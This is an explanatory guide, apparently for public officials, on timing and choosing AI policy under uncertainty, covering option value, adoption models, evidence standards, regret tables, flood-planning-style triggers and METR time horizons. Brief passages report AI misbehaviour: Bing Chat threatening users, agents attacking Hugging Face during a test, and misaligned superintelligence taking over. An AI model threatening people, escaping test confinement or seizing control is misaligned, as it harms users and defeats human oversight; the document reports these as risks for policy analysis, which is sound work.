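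Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to firms in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In their model, a firm can build a factory that makes one widget a year forever. If the factory costs 80, and a widget sells for 10 this year and for either 15 or 5 from next year, with equal odds, then building now brings an expected profit of 30 at an interest rate of 10%. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises brings an expected profit of 38.6 in today's money, so the firm should wait even though building now looks profitable.

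Fisher showed that the two option values have the same mathematical form and that, in both cases, postponing has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting and can still act on it. A ministry that postpones its retraining programme for two years gains little if it collects no data on jobs in that time.

Option value can be a reason either to regulate now or to wait. The OECD notes that the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may both be irreversible. A law creates an agency to enforce it and firms that profit from it, and both may resist repeal for decades. If a labour ministry builds training centres for a job that AI then takes over, it will not recover most of the money. Deployment is also hard to undo. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and schools may find it hard to give up AI tutors once teachers have reorganised their work around them.

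Whether "keep your options open" favours regulation therefore depends on how hard each step would be to reverse. The official can also make a measure easier to reverse. A rule that expires after three years unless parliament renews it commits the government to less than a permanent rule does, and renting classrooms for a programme commits it to less than building them.

### The case for slow adoption

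In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman use similar reasoning to ask how fast a society should adopt AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster occurs, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The harm is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable system does more damage when misused. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will occur, but it seems less likely the longer none does.

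When damages are large, a planner acting for society as a whole should let a sector switch once

αN − O > μλη [O/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g₁)].

The left side is the output the sector gains today. N and O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the current belief that there will ever be a disaster, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the loss to a sector that could not switch back, which is the output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage δ exceeds the output of the new one. The discount rate is ρ, and g₀ and g₁ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. As μ falls and the new technology improves relative to the old one, sectors switch one after another, starting with those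 where the damage would be smallest.

To illustrate the pace of adoption, Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a 20% chance of a disaster, arriving after 20 years on average. It would cause damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it grows by 3.8%, almost 60. Using the same numbers in the formula, the first sectors should switch after about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. A faster technology should start spreading sooner but take longer to reach the most dangerous sectors.

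Faster growth can justify slower adoption for two reasons. First, the damage from a disaster grows along with the technology. Second, when the technology could make the future much richer, a few years' delay is a small loss compared with the risk of spoiling that future.

The result depends on the damage being larger than everything the sector produces with the new technology. When Acemoglu and Lensman assumed smaller damages, faster growth called for faster adoption, although the planner should still adopt the technology gradually. Damage on that scale is conceivable in a power grid but hard to imagine in a payroll office, so the model gives the official little reason to keep AI out of the latter. However, uncertainty about the size of the damage favours waiting, because any chance of very large damage lengthens the best delay even if the expected damage is small.

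The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts or targets. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% chance of disaster by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, and answers to questions about such risks vary enormously with the wording. They acknowledge huge uncertainty about the model's parameter values. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI every week, so a slow start is no longer possible for the economy as a whole. The model is more useful for sectors that have hardly begun using AI.

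Private firms adopt the technology too early in the model because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company, for example, may profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. A tax on use could correct this if the government set it separately for each sector. A uniform tax would delay adoption, but sectors that endanger society but not their owners could still adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors choose freely and the others may not use the technology until a set date. Regulators would have to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

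### Learning by using AI

In the model, society learns about the danger as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and points out that Arrow and Fisher had made the same assumption about land. The assumption may be less suitable for AI. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that if regulators learn about harms from real-world use, faster adoption is generally favoured because it reveals the harms sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without deployment.

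This objection is serious for a labour ministry, because no laboratory test will show whether insurance companies will use AI to cut staff or to handle more claims. But learning by use works only when early harms are small enough to survive and correct. A school that tries an AI tutor for a year can limit the damage if pupils learn less. If an AI system takes down a national payment network, the regulator learns from it only after the disaster has happened.

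In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that AI is likely to have unintended consequences that are hard to reverse, and recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. This is similar to a sandbox, since both let some users go first. The remaining disagreement is about whether everyone else should have to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman call for further work on such experiments and acknowledge that early adoption might increase either the risk or how much is learned.

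*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a response to an early version of the paper on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raised two other objections. Rival countries with less reliable safety procedures may go ahead anyway. A regulator might also make AI riskier, for instance by pushing development towards open-source forms that are harder to monitor. The first objection is especially relevant to a small country, which can keep AI out of its schools for ten years but cannot keep out AI-generated disinformation from abroad. It may therefore give up the technology's benefits and still suffer some of the damage.

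### Problems that later AI might solve

Another argument for waiting is that future AI will be better than people at dealing with many of the problems it causes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines a strong version of this argument, which holds that alignment is the only problem worth working on now. On this view, if superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve everything else.

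MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, paying more people to search for drugs by hand today has limited value. But they argue that two kinds of problem cannot wait. One kind arises before AI can help with it. For example, a group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country, and the group would then control any superintelligence that came later.

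Other problems may arise late, but the chance to solve them closes early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons why this happens:

- **Precedents.** Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and may reach major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant space treaty has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged.
- **Time lags.** Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, and people need time to learn. Superintelligence would not necessarily speed these things up much.
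- **Ignorance of who will win.** The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having it all. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

The last of these depends on the winner keeping a promise that nobody can enforce, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such promises are very hard to make credible.

The official can apply this distinction to the parts of her programme. Writing course materials is like searching for drugs, because AI tutors may soon write better materials. Better AI may not shorten the time it takes to pass a law, agree terms with unions and employers, and train counsellors, so she could start with these tasks and leave most of the course content until later.

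The weakest step in the argument is the claim that much of this preparation is "low-cost when it is not needed". MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts. Their example is an "if-then commitment", a promise to act only if a test shows that AI has a dangerous ability. That would cost little if the ability never appeared. But their proposals also include spreading data centres across democratic countries, raising government salaries for AI experts, and possibly granting rights to digital beings. Some of these would be expensive, and they themselves warn that some rights could make it easier for AI to take over.

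The model of warning time assumes that the cost of preparing (K) is small compared with the damage (D). If so, preparing is sensible even when the danger is fairly unlikely, but someone has to check this for each measure. K would not be small for a programme to retrain a tenth of the workforce. The argument about precedents has a similar difficulty. If early AI rules can last for 60 years, as space law has, they matter a great deal, and so do any mistakes in them.

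### How much evidence should come before regulation

Option value and the evidence dilemma both leave open how much proof a government needs before it regulates AI. In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, partly because he thought regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued that "highly committal policy" should address only risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. They also wanted research on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds to what people can already do without it. For example, stopping a chatbot from writing scam scripts will achieve little if fraudsters can find the same scripts with a search engine.

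Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University go further in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They think that estimating the probability of a disaster from AGI is meaningless, because there are no past data to calibrate it, and that governments should not act on such estimates. Survey answers change with the wording of the question, which supports their doubts. But a government that declines to act is also relying on a judgement about p and q, even if it never states one.

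Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they ask for. Companies hold much of the information and choose what to publish. After its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, Microsoft never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to put dangers in writing, because a court may later read what they wrote. Some harms are also hard to measure, and researchers tend to study those that are easier to measure.

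A record without accidents can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had made nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and that this record led engineers to neglect warnings. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, years without a disaster lower the estimated risk, which with their numbers falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years. That inference is sound if the danger stays the same, but it is much weaker when developers release more capable systems every few months, because the safety of one model is little evidence that the next is safe.

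Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 measures, such as registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had adopted 14 of them at least in part, while the United Kingdom had adopted only one, a government institute for AI.

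Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco industry. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of SB 1047 used similar language. Casper and colleagues add that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors had industry ties it did not disclose. According to a later note, several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. Readers should know about such interests, but the interests do not show that the argument is wrong. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, since by 1965 researchers had studied large numbers of smokers who had fallen ill, while the mass-casualty risks that SB 1047 addressed were still predictions. Damage to the ozone layer, another of their examples, is a closer parallel because scientists predicted it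 before anyone detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that these proposals gave regulators no particular role. Asking for more proof before adopting a "highly committal" policy is also much like asking for more before adopting an irreversible one, which option value supports. The two sides mainly disagree about how far process rules commit a government. Casper and colleagues call the cost of registering too many models practically negligible. That is plausible for a large developer that already keeps such records, but less so for a small firm that has to document its security, computing power and risk assessments. Critics also fear that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation.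 Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is a proper use of evidence. But policymakers can misread information, and a company that reports honestly may be at a disadvantage if its competitors do not.

The standard of proof for a measure should also depend on its lead time. A government can wait for strong evidence before adopting a rule that takes effect in a month, because it can still act quickly once the evidence is available. It may have to start a measure that takes five years on weaker evidence, if the possible loss is large enough compared with the measure's cost.

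Requiring large employers to report job cuts due to AI would be a form of process regulation for the labour ministry. Over time, the reports would help the official estimate how many years pass between the first cuts and widespread layoffs, and so how likely a warning is to come too late. Employers might misreport their reasons for the cuts, so she would need to compare their answers with payroll records.

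## Choosing measures that hold up across several futures

The official can work out when to act by comparing lead time with warning time, but she also has to choose a measure. A measure that suits one of the UK scenarios may be useless in another, and nobody knows which future will occur. She can run a *stress test*, checking how each measure would perform in several scenarios, and then look for measures that do tolerably well in all of them.

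### How a stress test works

A small team can carry out a simple version in five steps.

1. List the measures. The official includes waiting, so that she has something to compare the others with. Her other candidates are a course on supervising AI agents and a course in care work and manual trades.
2. List the scenarios. She starts with the five UK scenarios and adds two futures missing from that set: a plateau in AI progress, and highly capable AI that few firms adopt.
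3. Score each pair. She estimates what each measure would cost in each scenario, including the harm it would fail to prevent. The Government Office for Science advises policy teams to ask, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?"
4. Find where each measure fails. The course on supervising agents helps few people in Transformation Economy, and the course in care and trades misses many of the new jobs in Augmented Growth.
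5. Revise the measures and test them again. She might fund training places now but choose the courses each year from data on vacancies, which would avoid the worst mismatch in either future. The programme would still fail in Take-Off if there were few vacancies of any kind, so she might add income support and run the test once more.

The procedure is a simple form of *robust decision making*, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They call a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. A strategy designed for the most likely future may do better if that future arrives, but it can fail badly if something else happens.

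Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. They used a computer model to generate many futures, which differed, for example, in how fast economies grew and how far growth was decoupled from environmental damage. No fixed strategy was robust, whether it kept to the current course or made a crash effort. The team then tried a strategy based on environmental milestones, searched for the future in which it did worst, and revised it. The revised version sets ten-year milestones but adjusts policy every year and takes account of cost. They also asked colleagues to imagine surprises, added these to the model and tested the strategy again. It still did poorly in a few futures, and they described accepting that as a wager that decision-makers should make knowingly.

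The official's test is much cruder, because she has seven scenarios and Lempert and colleagues recommend hundreds to millions. But she can search the way they do. Someone who wants to defend a measure should look hard for a future in which it fails, because a list of futures in which it works proves little. It is also safer to include a few implausible futures, which the team can remove later, than to leave out an important one and not prepare for it.

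Lempert and colleagues also cite psychological research suggesting that people prefer stories about one dramatic event to stories about gradual change. A labour ministry might therefore spend its workshop on a sudden wave of layoffs and overlook a slow decline in junior hiring.

### Comparing measures by regret

To compare the scores, the official can turn them into *regret*, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that occurs. If C(j, f) is the cost of measure j in future f, including any harm that remains, then

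Regret(j, f) = C(j, f) − min C(k, f),

where the last term is the cost of the cheapest measure k for that future. The costs below are illustrative, in billions.

| Measure | Slow progress | Continued progress | Very fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 200 | 150 |
| Build testing and monitoring capacity | 10 | 25 | 90 | 40 |
| Adopt strict rules now | 60 | 45 | 50 | 60 |

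If progress is very fast, strict rules cost 50 and waiting costs 200, so a government that waited has a regret of 150. Building capacity also has its largest regret in that future, but it is only 40. Strict rules have their largest regret if progress is slow, when they cost 60 and waiting costs nothing. A government that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible would therefore build capacity. This rule, known as *minimax regret*, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage and requires no probabilities.

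An official who does have probabilities can calculate the average cost instead.

| Measure | Average cost if the chances are 50% slow, 40% continued, 10% very fast | Average cost if they are 20%, 30% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 36 | 112 |
| Build testing and monitoring capacity | 24 | 54.5 |
| Adopt strict rules now | 53 | 50.5 |

Building capacity is much better than strict rules if the chance of very fast progress is 10%. If the chance is 50%, strict rules are better, but only by 4 billion.

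Lempert and colleagues advise analysts who use probabilities to ask how much those probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion. In this example, strict rules can beat capacity on average only if the chance of very fast progress is above one third, and they always do if that chance is above 56%. Between those figures, the answer depends on how likely slow progress is. Waiting does best on average only if very fast progress has less than about an 8% chance and slow progress more than 60%. Two advisers can therefore put the chance of very fast progress at 10% and 30% and still recommend the same measure.

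A ministry can make some choices without estimating probabilities. If a consultant offers a monitoring scheme that would cost 15, 30 and 95 in the three futures, the ministry can turn it down whatever it believes about AI, because building capacity is cheaper in all three. The scenarios alone are not enough to choose between capacity and strict rules, because each is cheaper in at least one future. For that choice, the minister has to judge how likely very fast progress is, or decide that avoiding large regrets matters more than keeping the average cost low.

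The regret rule also has faults, many of which Savage himself described. According to Lempert and colleagues, it can give too much weight to an unlikely disaster, it ignores how many people hold a view, and participants can manipulate the result. Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the winner. Suppose the ministry adds a ban on advanced AI to the list, at a cost of 100, 80 and 10. The rule rejects the ban because its largest regret is 100. But the lowest cost under very fast progress is now 10 instead of 50, which raises the largest regret of building capacity from 40 to 80. Strict rules now win because their largest regret is still 60. The official should therefore show her minister the whole table, not only the winning measure.

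The table also depends on whose costs she counts. Lempert and colleagues include disagreement about values in their definition of deep uncertainty, and tested their strategies against four ways of ranking outcomes. She could fill in the table once for public spending and once for lost wages. If the same measure ranks best both times, the treasury and the trade unions don't have to agree on which cost matters more.

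Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone wants a robust strategy. People unhappy with their present position may prefer a gamble that would bring very large gains in one future. A poor country that sees AI as its only chance to catch up might reasonably choose differently from a rich one looking at the same table.

### RAND's advice on planning for AGI

Sarma and colleagues apply this approach to AGI in their 2026 review for RAND. They begin with a common argument for planning on short timelines. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators may respond chaotically. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for experts, testing and monitoring that it could use anyway.

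The argument against preparation is that it has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Money spent on speculative dangers cannot go to present problems. Rules introduced too early may favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source development and hold back defensive uses of AI. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Sarma and colleagues also warn that, taken to extremes, the fear of catastrophe could justify almost any amount of spending.

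These hidden costs would raise the figures for strict rules in the regret table. If the figure for strict rules under slow progress is above 80, rather than 60, building capacity has the lower expected regret even when very fast progress has a 50% chance. An official who favours strict rules should therefore check that figure especially carefully.

Sarma and colleagues separate measures that are useful on any timeline from measures that make sense only on some, without choosing between the two arguments. For governments, the first group is technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination. These should remain useful even if a different kind of AI replaces today's, because they do not depend on one technical design. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short, and waiting to see what happens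 to jobs only if they are longer. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state their assumptions about timelines openly and review them as evidence comes in.

They also recommend basing different policies on different evidence:

| Policy | What it should respond to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Abilities that AI systems have demonstrated | A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it |
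| Research, infrastructure and talent | No particular forecast; support should be continuous | Programmes take years to mature, and stopping and starting is costly |
| Jobs and training | Observed effects, such as displacement and changes in wages | A government can measure these and adjust its response |

For security, a government needs access to the most advanced models before release and staff who can test them. Sarma and colleagues add that a dangerous ability matters more if it gives attackers a real advantage, which also depends on practical obstacles outside the model. They advise planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because they expect being caught unprepared to do far more harm than building testing capacity too early.

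Sarma and colleagues would let the labour ministry wait until job losses appear before expanding support for workers, provided the government builds the necessary systems in advance. Expanding unemployment insurance, creating places on retraining courses and setting up benefits that workers keep when they change employers can take years of legislation and administration. If AI replaced many office workers suddenly, even a well-prepared retraining programme might be inadequate, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

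For the official, this means passing the law and setting up the programme now, and deciding its size later. Data on displacement could guide its growth, although Sarma and colleagues are wary of thresholds that start a response automatically.

Their advice on research and infrastructure is less convincing as a plan for every future. Most of their review assumes that investment and progress continue, and they do not describe a long stagnation in detail. Technical experts would still be useful then, but data centres built for a boom might not be. Their advice is also aimed mainly at the United States, where staying ahead of competitors is a goal in itself. A smaller country could reasonably make its spending on computing power depend more on forecasts.

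Even a measure that is useful on any timeline takes time to put in place, which is a problem if timelines are very short. Some heads of leading AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their recommended preparations would not be ready by then. They conclude that governments should start immediately and prioritize whatever they can finish quickly. The official should therefore score each measure by when it will take effect rather than when the minister announces it.

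Language models drafted most of the review, so its details need checking. Human reviewers found wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist, and each co-author then checked every reference. The published text still misreads the AI Impacts question about occupations. The policy chapter is less vulnerable to such errors because it is mostly argument, which readers can judge for themselves.

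### Resilience or restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on keeping powerful AI in few hands. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. But they doubt that evidence will soon settle their dispute with people who expect an uncontrollable superintelligence, so they look for policies that both sides could support.

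*Nonproliferation* here means policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models. These might help contain a superintelligence. However, the knowledge to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Restriction would also make many services depend on a few models. A flaw in one model could affect all the services that use it at once, much as computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

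Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. Most of their proposals are meant to help whatever AI turns out to be. These proposals include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, setting up early warning systems, requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers. Much of their list matches RAND's, and the agreement carries some weight because Narayanan and Kapoor reject the probability estimates that many supporters of short timelines rely on.

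They put promoting competition, including by releasing open models, in a separate group. This would spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but it might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue it cautiously for now and be ready to change course. Since the effects differ between futures, listing scenarios isn't enough to decide whether to encourage open models, and their recommendation also depends on how likely they think superintelligence is, though they put no number on it.

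The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs but not their view of risk. He argued that AI develops abilities its makers do not foresee, and that this could justify extraordinary measures, such as preventing companies from selling dangerous systems. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of anticipated harm, burdens companies that did not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They think such measures need stronger justification, especially when resilience could address the same danger.

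Their main example is computer security. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found software flaws on a scale people cannot match. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to their own systems, so security improved without a ban on the tools. The same approach could work against biological attacks, for instance if suppliers screened orders for synthetic genetic material more carefully. That would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

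Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful. When malicious software first spread across the internet, attackers briefly had a large advantage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default either, and they think schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are at real risk.

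Resilience may come too late if progress is fast. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and conclude that restriction can delay misuse by only a few months. But the same short gap leaves little time to strengthen defences. Suppose hospitals need four years to secure their computer systems, and a dangerous ability reaches open models six months after a company first develops it. If the hospitals start work only when the company develops the ability, they would be exposed for three and a half years even if its model were restricted, and for up to four years if attackers could use that model from the start. To be secure before attackers have the ability, the hospitals would need to start years earlier.

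The LessWrong essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. It still says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because a country must not slow its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. People can thus support resilience for opposite reasons, which is desirable in a measure meant for several futures.

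Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic partly because they expect organisations to try out AI systems where little is at stake before trusting them with important decisions, and so to catch bad behaviour early. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, which weakens this reason for optimism because testing is a safe way to discover bad behaviour only if the system cannot reach the outside world.

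Restriction and resilience can also support each other. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evaluating models before release, if governments do it well, could give defenders time to prepare. A three-month delay would help little on its own, but it would help more if the government used it to repair the weakest hospital systems.

### When robust measures are merely cheap

A ministry that wants measures useful in every future may choose only those that cost little and offend nobody. Suppose it proposes a website that advises workers about AI. The website costs 1 billion in each future and prevents a little harm, so its total costs in the regret table are 1, 39 and 197 billion. It is better than waiting in two futures and costs only 1 billion in the other, but its largest regret is 147 billion, barely below the 150 billion for waiting.

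The website looks good when judged by whether it is "useful in every future" because that test compares it with doing nothing, rather than with the best measure available, as regret does. Narayanan and Kapoor describe many of their proposals as "no regret" policies, meaning that these would help in any future, even if other measures would help more. Even building capacity, which does best in the table, has a regret of 40 if progress is very fast.

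Lempert and colleagues found that robust strategies are often adaptive, but they warn that decision-makers can pretend to be adaptive to delay hard choices, hoping that time will solve the problem or that someone else will have to. For example, a ministry might pay for monitoring year after year without ever drafting the law that the results could make necessary.

Measures that hold up across several futures can be expensive or unpopular. Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes protecting fair labour markets, an issue parties fight elections over, and they suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. Expert agreement does not guarantee action either. Both camps support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026 that they had seen no concrete action on these from the US federal government.

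The case for expensive preparation also depends on assumptions about the future. In *Radical Optionality*, LawAI, a legal research institute, argues for keeping options open across a broad range of scenarios. LawAI assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, and that a technology so important to national security will inevitably need some government oversight. A minister who thought transformative AI almost impossible in that period would have much less reason to pay. The assumption is modest, but an official asking for the money should state it.

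To avoid a list of harmless projects, she can test the whole package as well as each measure in it. She adds up what the measures would achieve together, finds the scenario where the most harm remains, and asks what would reduce that harm, even if the answer is expensive or unpopular. In Transformation Economy, for example, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, so the answer might be several years of income support paid for by higher taxes. The minister may refuse, but should see the measure and its cost first.

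As with the retraining programme, the ministry can prepare strict rules without adopting them. In the table, strict rules cost 60 if progress is slow, mostly because firms have to obey rules that turn out to be unnecessary. Drafting the rules, consulting employers and training a few inspectors would cost far less.

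## Setting triggers for later action

A ministry that sets up a retraining programme now but leaves its size for later still has to settle when it will decide. Otherwise it can put off the decision from one budget to the next until the job losses have already happened. *Adaptive planning* means deciding now what the government will do later, and on what evidence. It requires something to measure, a level at which the government will act, and someone who must act when the measurement reaches that level.

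### How flood planners do it

London's flood defences are the best-known precedent. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, had to write its *Thames Estuary 2100* plan (2012) to protect more than a million people without knowing how fast the sea would rise. It worked with a rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100 but also considered an extreme of 2.7 metres. The agency risked wasting billions if it built for the extreme at once and leaving London exposed if it built only for 90 centimetres.

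The agency therefore listed its options, from raising the existing walls to building a new barrier, and worked out how much sea-level rise each could cope with. For each option, it estimated when the sea would reach that limit and subtracted the time needed to plan and build the next one. The result is a decision point, which moves earlier or later if the sea rises faster or more slowly than expected. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the walls, and reviews the plan regularly. In 2023 it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050.

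Even in flood planning, someone has to interpret the readings. Engineers want to close the barrier no more than about 50 times a year, because frequent use leaves too little time for maintenance. In the winter of 2013–14 it closed 50 times, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river. An automatic rule might have triggered work on a new barrier after that one wet winter, even though the closures were little evidence of sea-level rise.

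Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed a general method from such plans in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* and tested it on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Planners estimate the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goals, and then when that would happen in each scenario, which is the measure's "sell-by date". They draw the measures as lines on a kind of metro map, with stations where they can change from one measure to another. The map shows which early choices lead to a dead end. For the labour ministry, one such choice would be a ten-year contract with one college for one fixed course, even if it looked cheap in the first year. Planners also prepare responses in advance, some to keep the plan on course and others to correct it. If the plan's basic assumptions fail, they start again.

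An official setting triggers for AI has to act while the danger still looks far away, because she has only a few years of data on a measure that may double every few months. Flood planners, by contrast, have long tide records, and the sea rises by only millimetres a year.

### Where to set the trigger

Suppose an indicator doubles every d months, the danger begins at level D, and the response takes L months. During those L months the indicator grows by a factor of 2^(L/d), so the trigger has to be at

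T = D / 2^(L/d).

Suppose a measure must be in force when AI can complete software tasks that take a person 160 hours, or four working weeks. The table shows where to set the trigger.

| Time the response takes | Trigger if the indicator doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 95 hours | 119 hours |
| 12 months | 20 hours | 49 hours |
| 24 months, such as a new law | 2.5 hours | 15 hours |
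| 60 months, such as the retraining programme | 18 seconds | 25 minutes |

If the indicator doubles every four months, the trigger for a law that takes 24 months is 2.5 hours. Ministers would have to start on the law when AI could do an afternoon's work, and many voters would think them alarmist.

The last row shows that a capability trigger is no use for starting a five-year programme. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the model behind the original ChatGPT could already do tasks of about 30 seconds, so the government would have had to begin before most people had heard of the technology. The official can still use triggers for parts of the programme with short lead times, such as opening more places on an existing course.

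L must include the time needed to notice and confirm the reading. If that adds three months to the original 24 months, the trigger falls from 2.5 hours to 1.5 hours. For an indicator that grows by a fixed amount r each month instead of doubling, the trigger is D − rL. This formula suits sea levels and perhaps some labour statistics.

### METR's time horizon as an indicator

The figures in hours refer to METR's *time horizon*, probably the most widely quoted measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task an AI agent should complete successfully half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. It does not measure how long the AI works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

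METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b],

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. This does not mean an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks of around two hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

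Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period they cover. METR's original estimate was about seven months. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and estimated 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. At 89 days, the trigger for the two-year law would be about half an hour. Several later estimates, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute, are close to four months.

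The official would find that she has missed both triggers for a two-year law. Lee gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about three hours, which is above the 2.5-hour trigger. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed the trigger of about 15 hours in spring 2026, when METR put its horizon at 16 hours or more. If that horizon doubled every four months from March 2026, when METR tested the model, it would reach 160 hours around April 2027. A government that began legislating in late 2026 would have to finish within a few months to avoid a gap in protection.

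METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. The illustrative danger level of 160 hours was ten times that limit. To find a model's limit, testers need tasks it fails as well as tasks it completes, and the best models had begun to complete the hardest ones. METR had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, but a month later METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports a central estimate of 12 hours and a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress.

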